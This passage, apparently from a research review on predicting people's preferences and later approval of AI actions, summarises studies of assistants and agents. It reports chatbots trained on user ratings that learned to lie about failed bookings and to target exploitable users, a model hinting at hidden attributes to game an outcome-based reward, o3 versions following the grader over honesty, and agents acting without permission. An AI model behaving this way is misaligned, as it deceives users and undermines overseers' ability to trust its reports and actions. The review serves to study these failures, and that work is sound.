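Earp and colleagues wrote their 2026 defence before Marchegiani's paper appeared, but it addresses several of the same worries. Other critics had warned that a P4 might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and they quote another researcher's advice: "let's build them and find out". Peng's study of digital twins shows that the worry is justified, and Park's simulations show that better information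 can reduce the problem. Neither study fine-tuned a model on one patient's writings and tested it on medical choices, as the proposal requires.

Both sides misuse Park's results. Earp and colleagues correctly explain that the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, but then say "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. The surrogates' 68% isn't adjusted this way and comes mostly from questions about accepting or refusing treatment, not from survey questions with several possible answers. Marchegiani treats a similar figure, 84%, as the share of preferences the model got right, and argues that fine-tuning would almost certainly do worse than a prompt. In Park's revised study, fine-tuning raised a smaller model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. But that model learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, so the result doesn't show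 what fine-tuning on Alice's messages would do.

Earp and colleagues also suggest that a predictor could give families reasons to assess, such as an email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive in his friend's father's condition. A real email is good evidence even if the predictor found it. But Basu's results suggest that a language model can give a reason that had little influence on its prediction, so families should check the email itself rather than rely on the model's explanation.

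The case for predicting a patient's choices with AI is strongest when the patient has no surrogate or advance directive. Decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write directives, and even a mediocre prediction may be better than no information about what the patient wants.

Earp and colleagues also agree with a critic that a P4 should predict the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently. If a man would refuse an intravenous drug only because needles terrify him, they think the predictor should still recommend the drug. That recommendation may be good for him, but this approach makes the predictor harder to test. A study that scores predictions against patients' stated choices would count the recommendation as an error, and developers could excuse real errors by claiming to know the patient's deeper values.

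### Who should act on the prediction

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should follow that decision. A predictor can help only with the factual question, so even an accurate prediction doesn't determine what others should do. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a P4 worked well, surrogates and doctors might feel morally or legally bound to follow it, even when they thought another decision was in the patient's interests. Earp and colleagues reply that using a P4 should be optional and that humans should remain responsible for the decision. They accept that families could still feel pressure to use it, and recommend small trials to measure that pressure.

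Ahmad argues that wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation is worse than wrongly predicting that she would want it, because doctors and relatives can still reconsider treatment they have started. Suppose a family considers the first mistake four times as bad, and *p* is the probability that she would refuse. The expected harm is then 4 × (1 − *p*) if doctors withhold resuscitation and *p* if they attempt it. Withholding is better only if *p* is above 80%, so the family needs a well-calibrated probability, not just a prediction that she would refuse.

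People who have made these decisions for patients tend to want a predictor's help without being obliged to use it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor if it made their own predictions more accurate. None had used one, and they were discussing a hypothetical tool, mostly a population predictor. Some thought it would give them a starting point or a check on their own judgment. Others feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minority groups.

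The surrogates also generally thought that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision was made, including whether to use a predictor. Patients in earlier research disagreed. A hospital could therefore install a predictor that both groups support and still face a dispute when it contradicts a surrogate.

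## Training experiments with immediate and hindsight approval

Researchers judged the predictors in those tests by what people chose or said. Chatbot developers usually aim more broadly for an assistant whose answers people like, so they train it on people's ratings. If people rate an answer before they know how things turned out, training rewards immediate approval, and the assistant may get better at winning approval without becoming more helpful.

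### How ratings shape a model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
3. They fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores predict people's picks through the formula P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time.
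4. The language model answers new requests, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version in step 1.

A shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Nobody in these steps finds out what happened after the answer. That hardly matters for a poem, which a rater can judge by reading it. But someone rating advice about which television to buy has to predict whether she will be glad she bought it, and much of her evidence is the advice itself. The model can raise her rating by recommending a better television or by making her more hopeful about a bad one. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) says that developers still rely heavily on short-term signals of this kind.

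Ratings from real users have other problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in use, reports that people typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often skipped it when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. The developers used predicted thumbs-ups only to help rank candidate answers, not to train the chatbot directly. An assistant trained directly on such ratings might learn not to ask Ruth questions, even though asking is often the best way to find out what she wants.

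### Lying about a booking to get a thumbs-up

In an early experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked it to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

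The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful behaviour that tempted them, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

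Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made their simulated users exploitable, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. It does show that sensible ratings from most users aren't enough for a developer to rely on.

The traveler would at least discover at the airport that a flight confirmation was false. If the chatbot had received its rating then, lying would have been a poor strategy.

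### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a training method based on this idea. They distinguish two ways to value an interaction between a person and an AI system. In slightly simplified notation:

Foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution the customer needs, and *z* is her state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things turn out for her, given *s* and what she goes on to do. E is the average over possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In foresight value, those probabilities are her own beliefs, b(s | z), which the conversation may have changed. In hindsight value, the probabilities come from a world model, an AI model that predicts outcomes from information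 *w*, which can exclude the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying the cheapest suitable television is worth 1 to her, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the chatbot falsely tells her that the cheapest set is 8K and she is 90% sure it is, the foresight value of the conversation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and the value is 0. Training on foresight therefore rewards the lie. The hindsight value of the lie is −1 because the set is not 8K, so training on hindsight rewards the truth.

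Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes of purchases because they couldn't have thousands of real people live with bad ones. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as both the customer and the world model. The customer talked to chatbots from two shops and decided what, if anything, to buy from each. The world model then revealed whether each purchase met the customer's requirement, and the customer picked the shop with the better service. The researchers used these comparisons in otherwise ordinary training. In the ordinary version, the customer picked a shop before learning how the purchases turned out.

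In simulation, a Llama-2-7B chatbot with ordinary training earned average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true utility of customers' decisions was −0.71. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. In one test where no television was 8K, the ordinary chatbot said that two of them were, while the hindsight chatbot said that none was.

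### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama-3-8B chatbot, one with ordinary training and one with hindsight training, on 200 people. There were 10 shopping scenarios, and ten people used each version in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

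| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (rate of returning the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility was −1 for an unsuitable item and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

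A developer who saw only the first row would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and might have picked the worse one. Customers of the ordinary chatbot would have been better off on average if none of them had bought anything, since that would have scored 0. True utility is also the fairest comparison of outcomes because it includes the people who didn't buy, whereas the regret figures depend on who bought something, which the chatbots influenced.

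The experiment is good evidence that people withdraw approval when they learn that a chatbot has misled them, and that training can take this into account. It is much weaker evidence about later endorsement. The participants didn't choose their requirements or take a television home. They learned one fact about it, whereas a real buyer might insist on 8K and discover after a month that she can't see the difference. Returning an item is also a rough measure of regret, since people keep things they regret buying if returning them is too much trouble. The chatbots were small even by 2024 standards, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current assistants.

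People who didn't buy anything got no further information, so if the chatbot had wrongly talked a customer out of a good purchase, the customer would never have found out. Researchers who ask patients what they think of a past decision have a similar problem, because they can't ask anyone who died after doctors withheld treatment.

Even buyers learned only about the item they had bought. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had suitable ones at $950 and $770, but a hindsight-trained chatbot told him that only the $950 one was suitable. He bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so learning that afterwards would not have exposed the mistake. True utility was 770/950, or 0.81. This kind of hindsight gave the chatbot no incentive to mention the cheaper machine.

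A follow-up can also come too soon. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the unseen future can matter. Suppose each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and the best and worst possible values of a single period are r_max and r_min. If the evaluator sees *N* periods ahead, the rest can change the difference in value between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

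When γ is 0.9, this is 31% of the largest possible difference for *N* = 10 and 4% for *N* = 30. The guarantee is therefore weak if the follow-up is early or the person cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

In one of the 2024 experiments, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave the chatbot better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but a developer who surveyed real users after one cigarette would have the same problem.

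### When the simulator is wrong

The proof also assumes that the evaluator sees the actual outcomes, but simulated outcomes can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do limited harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't raise its score by distorting its answers. To test a weaker simulator, they had Llama-2-7B, the model they were training, predict the outcomes itself. True utility after training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger simulator and −0.71 with ordinary training.

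That is encouraging, but checking whether a dishwasher has adjustable racks is much easier than predicting how a trip will go. Suppose a 40-minute connection in Madrid would save Ruth £50, but missing it would cost her £300. If the simulator estimates a 5% chance of missing it when the true chance is 30%, the short connection looks £35 better on average but is actually £40 worse. The assistant can't change that estimate by describing the connection favourably, but training will still teach it to book short connections, because the simulated Ruth is nearly always pleased with the result. In general, training favours whatever the simulator overrates, even if the assistant never deceives anyone.

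A simulator can also predict the outcome correctly but get the person's reaction wrong. Liang and colleagues tested for this in 10 shopping scenarios with 30 people each. Their simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all 10. But the customer in these scenarios has a fixed requirement, and comparing the simulation with the majority leaves out the people who disagreed.

Other comparisons have been less favourable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the service too highly. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were inflated by 18% of the scale. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026)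 found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

An assistant trained on such agreeable customers could easily learn to expect that no customer will mind an unexpected £200 charge. Its training scores might not reveal the problem. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a test of simulated users, found that the simulated users' most common failure barely affected the agent's reward.

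Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, think that training on outcomes is risky even when the outcomes are real, because it can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Their method has an overseer score each step by how useful it seems likely to be, and never uses later results to reward earlier steps. A system then gains nothing from a plan that succeeds only through later steps the overseer doesn't understand.

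In a version that did use outcomes, one model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a second, fixed model decided whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. When the first model's reward depended on the outcome of that decision, it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others.

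Farquhar and colleagues cite this result in reply to Liang's group, and argue that future superhuman systems would be safer with approval given in advance. But they accept that their method can't stop a model from flattering its overseer, the problem hindsight was meant to solve, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems. For shopping advice, hindsight seems the better choice, because the chatbot has little opportunity to arrange the outcome. An assistant that runs someone's calendar and inbox has far more opportunity. If its reward depended on a survey a week after Ruth's trip, it could learn to message her the evening before the survey about how much she had saved. Her answer would then have the same defect as any other approval an agent has influenced.

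### Learning from what happened later

Developers can avoid simulation by waiting for real outcomes, as some shopping systems already do. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for choosing which products to show people, includes a model that predicts whether a purchase will lead to another within 14 days. Its developers train on an example only once its outcome is fully known. Otherwise, they would count a customer who would return on day ten as one who never returned. Because these outcomes arrive late, the developers keep this model separate from the one that learns from immediate feedback.

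A second purchase is real behaviour, but it isn't endorsement. People also buy again out of habit, or because the first one broke.

Waiting is most useful when people can't see at first whether an agent has succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the conversations that simulated customers seemed happy with that day. The customers couldn't see the company's database. One asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. That conversation became a training example, and 80% of the training examples were failures.

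After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%. Another copy, which learned only from conversations that had really succeeded, rose from 28% to 35%, though it got worse at other kinds of customer service. These figures are rough because there were only three runs of each version and 20 airline tasks in the test. But it is fairly clear that the collapse happened because customers were wrong about what had happened in their conversations. They were sincere, and the model that interpreted their reactions had understood them correctly.

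Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions instead, such as returns, repeated requests and cancellations, because people don't return things just to be polite. For example, a customer whose flights were never cancelled will eventually notice the charge. The proposal is untested, and it would miss people who regret a decision but do nothing about it.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optional mode, trained for long-term well-being, for chatbots that give personal advice. Developers would ask users days or weeks later about outcomes such as regret. They would first use the answers to evaluate the chatbot, and would train it on them only once researchers had validated them.

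In practice, such answers are scarce and hard to interpret. If Ruth regrets her trip, the developer still has to work out which of forty messages was to blame. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, so that the chatbot gets feedback sooner. Training would then rely on a forecast again, although the developer could keep checking it against real answers. They also accept that follow-ups can be biased and intrusive, and that a chatbot trained for people's long-term good may become paternalistic. They would let users turn the mode off and overrule its advice. They argue for this kind of training but don't test it.

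### Models that follow the grader

Training on later satisfaction could produce an assistant whose goal is for Ruth to be glad, or one whose only goal is a good survey score. The two may behave identically as long as every trip ends with a survey.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell such models apart. They define "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

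The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives results for versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

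The later version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership didn't want it. In coding tests where the grader's supposed style preferences conflicted with those of users, later versions sided with the grader more often on average, though the trend varied between tests.

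These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. The graders were automated, and nobody has run the same test on a model trained on people's later satisfaction. But Højmark and colleagues found that a different model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour much further towards the grader's supposed preferences after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

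A developer who trains an assistant on follow-up surveys should therefore also check trips that no survey will cover. If the assistant has only learned to get good survey responses, it may book carefully when it expects Ruth to be surveyed and otherwise choose whichever flight is easiest to book.

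## Studies of AI agents acting for real users

A few studies have asked people about something an AI agent did for them, or recorded what they did with its work afterwards. Most of the training experiments, by contrast, used simulated customers, and even the real participants in the shopping study did not receive a television.

### Agents that traded people's belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in which 69 of the company's employees bought and sold their own belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

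Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one counted. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time, in that version and one other. In the remaining two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference.

People with the weaker model got worse prices. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Those are large differences when the median price was only $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. (The price estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding good trading partners.)

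Participants' ratings barely reflected this. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked the four versions by what their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results.

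Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The rankings support this only weakly because they come from just 28 people. The true share who would prefer the Opus results could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, so people may have had no preference or quite a strong one. People were also more satisfied with deals made by Opus, by 0.2 points out of 7, but this difference could easily be chance.

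The fairness ratings are closer to showing no difference at all, but averaging them may hide one. If one end of the scale meant that the deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, a strong agent would push ratings one way when it sold and the other way when it bought. Its average would be close to 4 however hard it bargained.

### Why satisfaction can miss a worse outcome

People usually see only the deal they got. Suppose a man tells his agent he would take $30 for a bike, and it sells for $38. He is pleased and never finds out that another agent would have got $65. Buyers in the simulated shopping experiment also saw only the deal they got.

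That can't fully explain the results of Project Deal, because Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before asking for their opinions. The markets differed in more than price, so someone whose Haiku agent found a book she had wanted for years could reasonably prefer that result to getting a few dollars more for a lamp. Some of the 11 people who ranked Haiku higher may therefore have been right about which result was better for them.

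The losses were also easy to overlook. In the market that counted, people made about five small purchases and sales each. A weaker agent would have cost them roughly $2.50 a deal, or around $13 in total. Few people would add that up, and nobody had told them that some agents were worse than others.

Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of whether people like what they got, but finding out whether an agent could have done better requires comparing its results with another agent's, as Anthropic did with prices. Ruth may give her assistant five stars for years even if it regularly books hotels that cost £15 more than they need to.

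The ratings in Project Deal also came before anyone had received the goods or knew which market was the real one, so they measure approval at that moment. A buyer might feel differently about the bike after trying it. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, the company that made the agents, and 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Of the participants who were asked, 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

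One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had predicted his taste almost perfectly, and a test that compared its choice with his tastes would have counted the purchase as a success, even though people rarely need two of the same snowboard. A short interview about what someone wants to buy can easily miss what they already own.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of automatic purchasing, similarly argues that even if a product suits someone, whether an agent should buy it depends on the agent's grounds for acting, the price, how urgent the purchase is and whether the buyer can reverse it. The study found that current models often commit to purchases that people would not want an agent to make. The researchers have not yet tested this with users' own purchase histories or in live shops, so it isn't clear how often real customers would object.

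### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally and colleagues studied what people thought of an agent's actions as well as its results. They had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. Each student used it for five everyday tasks and rated it from 1 to 5 after each one. The table shows the average ratings.

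| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited because there might have been something to add or leave out.

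The students were much more relaxed about the assignment check, although a mistake there could have meant handing in the wrong file. The agent only told them which file to submit, so they could check its answer before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people object most to irreversible actions that other people will see. This fits the ratings, but the two tasks differed in other ways too, and a student might care more about a professor's opinion than about whether an action can be undone.

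Smaller surprises also bothered some students. The schedule was useful, but eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved it as a file without telling them.

This is good evidence that people want to see an email before an agent sends it, but weaker evidence that they regretted the delegation. The researchers never asked students directly about regret, but counted it as delegation regret when students rated the result as successful but were uncomfortable with how the agent had acted. People asked to name the riskiest part of a task may also name a risk that doesn't bother them much. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so students may have trusted the agent less partly because they thought the email was worse.

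Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email came second, after a simple file search, so some of the reaction may have been surprise at seeing the agent act for the first time. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account, so no professor read it. Pochampally and colleagues expect people to mind more when the email is real, which seems likely. All 20 students used the same agent, in a version that sends emails without a preview.

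None of the students rejected the agent altogether. On average, they rated their agreement that they would use it in future with the right safeguards at 4.45 out of 5. Nobody asked them again weeks later, when some might have forgotten the email and others might have become warier of letting an agent write to people.

### People who have lived through a failure

More experienced users seem less troubled when agents fail. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 73 people who often used agents each read about and judged five kinds of failure, such as an agent claiming to have updated a file it hadn't touched. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They also rated themselves 0.87 points more likely to delegate again.

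This looks like people overestimating how bad a failure will be, as they do in many affective forecasting experiments, but the study compared different people instead of asking the same people to predict a reaction and later report it. The failures some participants had experienced may have been milder than the ones others imagined. The study was also of frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a disastrous experience.

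Users can also give a failure a low severity rating even when it makes extra work for them. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the repair by hand, but rated the failure only slightly serious.

People also forget failures unless reminded. At the start of the study, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific time an agent had failed them in this way. None of them mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later judged that failure said they had experienced it. So Ruth will probably report fewer problems if a developer asks her whether anything went wrong than if the developer asks whether the assistant changed her plans without telling her.

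Asking about specific failures doesn't help if people never noticed them, and a satisfied user may not know what the agent did. Participants generally expected the kinds of failure they considered most serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to spot.

### What approving an action means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans, so a click on "allow" is weak evidence of endorsement.

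People also approve things they have said they don't want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel preparations. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading their private messages.

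Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. One group then set general rules for the assistant, most of which told it to ask first. In 56 cases, the assistant asked someone in this group to approve an unrequested action of a kind that person had earlier said it should never take. They approved 24 of those requests (43%).

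Participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, since twelve dollars for travel insurance sounds more sensible than "an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for", the earlier question's wording. They may also have clicked "allow" without much thought, especially as no real money was involved. Yan can't tell which happened. Participants' ratings of how much control they felt don't help, because the ratings were high in every group, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through.

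At the end, participants saw a list of the actions that had gone through and said whether each was fine, not what they wanted, or something they weren't sure about. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't report their answers, which would show how often people stood by their approval when they looked again, even if only a few minutes later.

### Regret in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of regret in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They were studying what they call disempowerment, which happens when people form false beliefs, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

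A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". When the rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that the person had actually been harmed, such as expressions of regret like "I can't believe I listened to what you said".

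Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In a typical case, someone sent a partner, ex-partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. Some said the message hadn't sounded like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Unlike the students, who mostly objected to the agent sending their email, these people had sent the messages themselves and regretted the content.

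The 0.018% is a minimum, because the researchers could find regret only if people came back to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone whose relationship ended after she sent Claude's message may not have told Claude. The figure is also a share of all conversations, and about 40% of those were about software development, where this kind of regret is unlikely. A more useful figure would be the share of people who regretted sending a message Claude had written, out of everyone who sent one, but the transcripts often don't show whether the person sent it.

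Measuring regret also misses people who never realise that anything went wrong. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations, more than twice as many. Some of these people ended relationships or lost money because of conspiracy theories that Claude had encouraged, but most still believed the theories and expressed no regret.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares these ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

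| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Above average |
| Signs that the person had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the person had acted against their values | Well below average |

People seem to rate these conversations highly until they recognise the harm. However, the low ratings in the last row partly reflect how the researchers identified those conversations. They often identified them by the regret people expressed, and someone who has just expressed regret to Claude is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

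The high ratings are more informative, though they don't prove that people prefer these answers. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. Users also choose which conversations to rate. But if people disliked having Claude write their personal messages or judge their partners, they would probably give lower ratings. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore risk rewarding drafts that people later regret.

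### Returns, rejections and repairs

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do instead of asking them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which an online retailer used generative AI in several parts of its business. The researchers tracked returns for a year after each purchase to check whether the AI had persuaded people to buy things they didn't want. Return rates fell by 3.9% when the retailer used AI for product descriptions and by 11.4% when it used AI for marketing messages.

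It is encouraging that returns did not rise, because they probably would have if the AI had misled many customers. But returns miss some unhappy customers here too, as the researchers acknowledge. The AI was also working for the seller, and customers still chose what to buy. More can go wrong when an agent buys something for someone, because that person may not see the description before the parcel arrives.

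Software projects keep much better records, because they log every later change to a piece of code. A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people on the project can accept or reject. According to research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), only 35.7% of rejected pull requests from agents reflected clear agent failures. A project might reject good code, for example, because someone else has already fixed the problem.

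Acceptance of an agent's code isn't clear evidence that the user approves of it. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of a human review. If nobody looked at the code, it may remain only because nobody has yet had a reason to remove it.

Once a project has accepted the code, whether agents seem to have done as well as people depends on whether researchers count later removals or corrections. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the removal rate was 11% higher for agents' code than for people's, a difference that could have been chance. The correction rate was 49% higher for agents' code.

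Cancellations are also an unreliable sign of regret in travel bookings. A traveller might cancel a flight she was happy with because a wedding was postponed, or keep one she dislikes because she can't get a refund. A developer who counts only cancellations would also miss someone who keeps every booking but spends an hour changing her seat, adding a bag and moving the hotel to the right night.

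## How to check a prediction of later endorsement

To check whether an agent correctly predicted a user's reaction, a developer needs to record the agent's prediction before it acts and compare it with the user's judgment afterwards. Weather forecasters have long checked their forecasts this way. A complaint or a cancelled booking isn't enough on its own, because it shows how the user reacted but not whether the agent expected it.

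### Recording the forecast

Before the assistant buys Ruth's ticket, it records what someone will ask her, when they will ask, and how likely it thinks she is to say yes.

| Question for Ruth | When | Forecast chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Are you happy to keep this booking? | Wednesday, noon | 85% |
| Was the assistant right to buy this ticket without asking you? | A week after the trip | 75% |
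| Was the assistant right to buy this ticket without asking you? | Three months after the trip | 80% |
| Do you wish it had waited until morning? | A week after the trip | 15% |

The assistant must not be able to edit this record. The delays should also be fixed in advance, or a developer could keep postponing the follow-up until Ruth has calmed down. The follow-up question should use the recorded wording, because Levine and colleagues showed that changing the question can produce what looks like a forecasting error.

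A researcher or a separate survey system should collect Ruth's answers, not the assistant. She might be polite to the assistant, and it could phrase the question in a way that favours its own forecast.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability that the user will endorse action *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and wrong. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

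Suppose the assistant takes 100 actions and forecasts a 95% chance of endorsement for each, but Ruth endorses only 80. Each endorsed action adds 0.05², or 0.0025, and each of the other 20 adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The total is 18.25, so the score is 0.1825. If the assistant had said 80% every time, it would have scored 0.16.

| Forecasts for the 100 actions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% for every action | 0.1825 |
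| 80% for every action | 0.16 |
| 90% for 80 actions, of which Ruth endorses 72, and 40% for the other 20, of which she endorses 8 | 0.12 |

Predicting 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but Ruth's assistant can't use that prediction to identify which actions she will object to. The forecasts in the last row are also calibrated, and they separate out a group of actions that she usually rejects. An assistant needs to be able to identify such actions to know when to ask her.

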